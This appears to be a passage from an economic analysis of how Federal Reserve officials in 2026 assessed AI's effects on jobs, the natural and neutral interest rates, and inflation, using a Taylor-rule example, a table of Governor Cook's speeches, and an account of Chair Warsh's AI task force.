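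Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of output, and AI then allows 98 of them to produce 103. Sales rise by 3 percent and two people are out of work. The Fed cuts rates, and customers now want 105 units. If the two unemployed people can do the extra work, firms hire them and output rises with little pressure on prices. But if they are programmers and firms need electricians, firms have to outbid each other for electricians who already have jobs. Wages and prices rise, and the programmers remain unemployed.

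An interest-rate rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 shows how much depends on which case applies. One common version is

policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + (u* − u)

Here u is the unemployment rate, and u* is the natural rate, the lowest unemployment rate the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. The neutral rate, r*, is the interest rate after inflation that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If unemployment rises by half a point and u* stays the same, the rule lowers the policy rate by half a point. If AI has also raised u* by half a point, the rule leaves the policy rate unchanged. The Fed doesn't follow a formula, but it faces the same choice between cutting rates and holding them, and nobody can observe u* directly. Barr, who made a similar argument a week before Cook, warned that policymakers might struggle to tell structural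 changes from cyclical ones as they happen.

Both governors also thought AI could raise the neutral interest rate, r*. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers, and Barr added that households may save less if they expect their wages to grow faster. He had already raised his long-run estimate of r* modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity. He concluded that "the AI boom is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates." Cook thought the effect could reverse later, for instance if more income went to the well-off.

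However, an economy can grow strongly and still have slack. If AI raises what the economy can produce by 5 percent and spending rises by only 3 percent, slack grows, and the Fed could cut rates without much risk of inflation. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, has put more weight on this possibility. *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Warsh has described productivity gains from AI as a positive supply shock that would let the economy grow faster without inflation. Cook also expects AI to raise productivity and eventually lower inflation, but she doubts that it will do so soon enough to offset the demand that AI investment is creating now.

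### Applying the argument to coders and graduates

Cook's argument applies to coders only if AI has left some of them unemployed and stronger spending can't get them hired. Crane and Soto's estimate of 500,000 missing coder jobs doesn't establish either condition. Many of the people who would have held those jobs probably work elsewhere, so they are neither unemployed nor part of labor-market slack. The recovery in software job postings up to mid-2026 suggests that employers still want more coders when conditions improve. But senior roles made up most of that recovery, so Cook's argument may fit junior coders better than experienced ones.

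Graduates are a harder case, because their unemployment could be slack even if AI caused it. A 23-year-old who cannot get a job as a junior analyst hasn't spent twenty years learning one trade, and could work in sales or education if employers there were hiring. Stronger spending might therefore lower graduate unemployment even if AI had permanently reduced the number of junior analysts that firms need. The graduates might end up in jobs that don't require a degree, a loss to them that the Fed could not fix.

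Rate cuts may not help even if AI is not the cause of the weakness. If beginners struggle because their colleagues work from home and cannot train them, as Emanuel and colleagues argue, lower interest rates will not bring those colleagues back to the office. Lower rates will not bring back jobs that firms have moved abroad, either. The cause matters to the Fed mainly because it helps show whether stronger spending would get people hired. Remote work and offshoring would support Cook's conclusion about rate cuts almost as well as AI would, though without the productivity boom in her account.

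Vacancies and unemployment rising together would be one sign of a mismatch between workers and jobs, because employers could not fill their openings with the people available. In 2026 the job openings rate rose while unemployment fell, as usually happens when demand for labor strengthens. A mismatch among a group as small as young graduates might still not show up in the national figures.

If weak hiring is mainly cyclical, Cook's argument does not apply and rate cuts would help. Cook had said in Miami three weeks earlier that youth unemployment tends to be more cyclical than the national rate. Iscenko and Curto Millet go further and blame the Fed's rate increases for much of the fall in hiring for exposed jobs. Attributing such a slump to AI could do lasting damage. Barr cited research by Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues showing that people who start their careers in a weak labor market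 can earn less for years. The opposite mistake, cutting rates to fight unemployment that does not reflect slack, would add to inflation.

So far neither mistake could have been large. The missing coder jobs could have raised national unemployment by about 0.3 points at most, so the policy rate under Taylor's rule would change by no more than that. Inflation matters more. Barr put it at 3 percent in February, and by April it had reached an estimated 3.8 percent. Under the rule, that increase alone would raise the policy rate by 1.2 points (0.8 × 1.5). Even an official who believed all the weakness among coders was cyclical would have had little reason to want lower rates.

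### Cook's statements after February

Cook described AI's effect on jobs in four speeches between February and September.

| Date | AI and jobs | Unemployment | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Evidence of a transition has emerged, though not yet in the aggregate | 4.3% | Cuts may not cure unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation |
| 27 May | No conclusive evidence yet that job losses are coming before job gains | 4.3% | Hold, but ready to raise |
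| 15 July | The most dire predictions have not come true | 4.2% | Hold, with risks strongly weighted toward inflation |
| 28 September | Limited evidence of widespread disruption | Falling | Voted for an increase earlier that month |

In a May speech at Stanford University, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, Cook (2026) said that job losses from AI could come before job gains, but that "we do not have conclusive evidence of this occurring yet". She described the labor market as largely stable, with unemployment in line with estimates of the natural rate. In a Fed survey she cited, the vast majority of small businesses said AI had not changed their labor costs. This is weak evidence about entry-level workers, since a firm can replace a junior employee with a more senior one and spend the same amount. Many of the businesses she heard from expected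 AI to fundamentally change how they worked, though it had not yet done so.

By July, Cook thought the risks to employment had diminished. She still called an AI-driven job transition a significant risk, but no greater than a year earlier. She acknowledged that low hiring was especially hard on people entering the labor market, and suggested long-term structural shifts, excessive hiring after the pandemic, and working from home as possible causes. She did not name AI as a cause, although "structural shifts" could include it. Her source was Lambert and Schindler's May paper, in which the effect of AI on junior hiring shrank sharply once they accounted for remote work.

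The September speech in Oakland, California, was mostly about prices. In *Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy* (Cook 2026), she expected productivity gains to lower inflation modestly within a few years, but too late to offset the broader price pressures building in 2026. She called the labor market broadly balanced and improving, and considered it able to withstand higher interest rates. The phrase "limited evidence" comes from Irwin's summary and is not a direct quotation. Irwin applied it to widespread disruption, so it does not rule out damage to particular groups.

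These statements are compatible because they answer different questions. In February, Cook considered whether any sign of a transition had appeared, and evidence from two groups was enough to say yes. In May, she considered whether job losses exceeded job gains, and she required conclusive evidence. The September statement addressed whether disruption had become widespread. AI could be reducing demand for coders and new graduates without affecting enough people to change the May or September answers.

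Her emphasis did change, though. In February she said the country "appear[ed] to be approaching" a historic reorganization of work, and in May she said it "could be". The two speeches come closest to conflicting on whether job losses had begun to arrive ahead of job gains. In February she warned that displacement might come before job creation, then said that the transition had begun and cited the coders and graduates as evidence. In May she said that job losses ahead of gains "may still be on the horizon". Neither her May outlook nor her July speech mentioned coders or recent graduates.

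She did not explain the change, and the evidence published in the meantime was mixed. Crane and Soto's March paper supported her claim about coders better than the evidence she had given, but she did not cite it in her May outlook or in July. Software job postings recovered in the first half of the year. In August, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a wider overall gap for young workers in exposed jobs, but a much weaker one within firms. A more cautious reading in September was reasonable, but the evidence did not show that the problems of coders and graduates had gone away.

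### AI as a cause of inflation

The Fed voted unanimously in September to raise interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, according to Saphir (2026), in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*. Inflation was 3.4 percent in August and had been above the Fed's target for more than five and a half years. Warsh and Cook both voted for the increase, although they differ in how much they expect from AI's productivity gains.

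Cook said in July that tariffs and the conflict in the Middle East had contributed most to inflation over the past year. AI investment added to it by raising the prices of chips, software and electricity. In May and July, she noted that companies had carried out only a small part of the more than $1.5 trillion in data-center plans they had announced, so she expected the pressure to continue. On 1 October, she told John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, that this was one of her main concerns for 2027.

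In February, Cook worried that AI would cause unemployment that the Fed could not fix by cutting interest rates. By the autumn, AI was affecting her decisions mainly through the prices of things that data centers use. She said that some of these price increases came from a shift in spending toward AI and should ease as supply catches up, and that the Fed's tools were "too blunt to target narrow sectors". She was more concerned about competition for construction workers and energy, which raises costs for everyone else.

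The Fed is also limited in what it can do for coders because interest rates affect the whole economy. A rate low enough to restore hiring at software firms would also encourage spending on houses, cars and data centers. Higher rates discourage hiring throughout the economy, which affects people without a job more than people who have one. Cook's statement that the labor market could withstand higher rates fairly described the national figures. But if low hiring is cyclical, a rate increase would make a difficult market harder for the new entrants she had discussed in July.

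### Barr and Jefferson in the autumn

Barr's reading changed less than Cook's. In February he had said that AI had not yet substantially affected total employment. On 29 September he said that it had not yet materially affected the labor market, but that governments and businesses should prepare now, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Barr*. His case for preparing rests on what could happen later and on what he called in February a discouraging record of helping workers through such changes.

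Barr returned to the subject at Yale University on 12 November, in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (Barr 2026). He said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, and even some evidence that AI was adding jobs. But he also saw signs that AI might be replacing labor in some sectors, "especially for younger, less-experienced workers", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). This is close to his February position and fits the studies of young workers in exposed jobs.

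He did begin to sound somewhat more pessimistic about the future. In February he expected disruption to be "relatively short term, even if painful". In a later speech that the Federal Reserve published, he said that workers could suffer large and persistent harm after a major new technology spreads. At Yale he also warned that the gains might go mostly to investors. Labor's share of national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, after staying between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. The decline began long before generative AI, so the figure is poor evidence of AI's effects so far, though AI could lower labor's share further.

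Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson discussed productivity the next day in *Speech by Vice Chair Jefferson on new technology, old questions* (Jefferson 2026). Productivity is relevant to jobs because, in Cook's February argument, output stays strong while people lose work. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent a year in the two years before her July speech, which fits the first part of that argument. But Barr said the faster growth began with the labor shortage after the pandemic, when firms invested in labor-saving technology, and with a surge in new businesses. He thought generative AI might have contributed recently, but that too few firms had been using it to explain much of the growth. Fast productivity growth alone therefore doesn't show that AI is displacing workers.

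### Warsh's task force

Warsh has asked more questions about AI than he has answered. At the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August, he called AI "a new variable" and asked whether and when it would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity. He appointed a task force to examine what AI means for Fed policy and make recommendations by the end of 2026. Its members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. All three know the technology or its economics well, but they have ties to companies that sell AI or to investors who profit from it.

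The task force held a public forum in San Francisco on 16 November. Five days later, the task force had not settled how fast AI would spread, which workers it would affect most or how the Fed should set interest rates in response, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026). Warsh wanted to know what AI would do over the next six, 12 and 18 months, and whether workers, consumers or owners of capital would benefit.

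Andreessen argued that regulation would slow AI's effects in health care, education, housing, law and government, limiting both job losses and economic growth. If he is right, job losses should appear first in lightly regulated work such as software, which is one more reason to watch coders' employment. But what happens to coders would then be a poor guide to what will happen to nurses or teachers.

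Stephanie Aliaga of JPMorgan, who also took part in the discussions, estimated that 72 percent of current work tasks were exposed to AI, other software and some robotics, including technology much older than ChatGPT. She also asked how the Fed could monitor changes in people's tasks at work. Neither the monthly household survey nor the payroll survey would show that a firm had given a junior analyst's work to AI while keeping the analyst, or had decided not to hire another.
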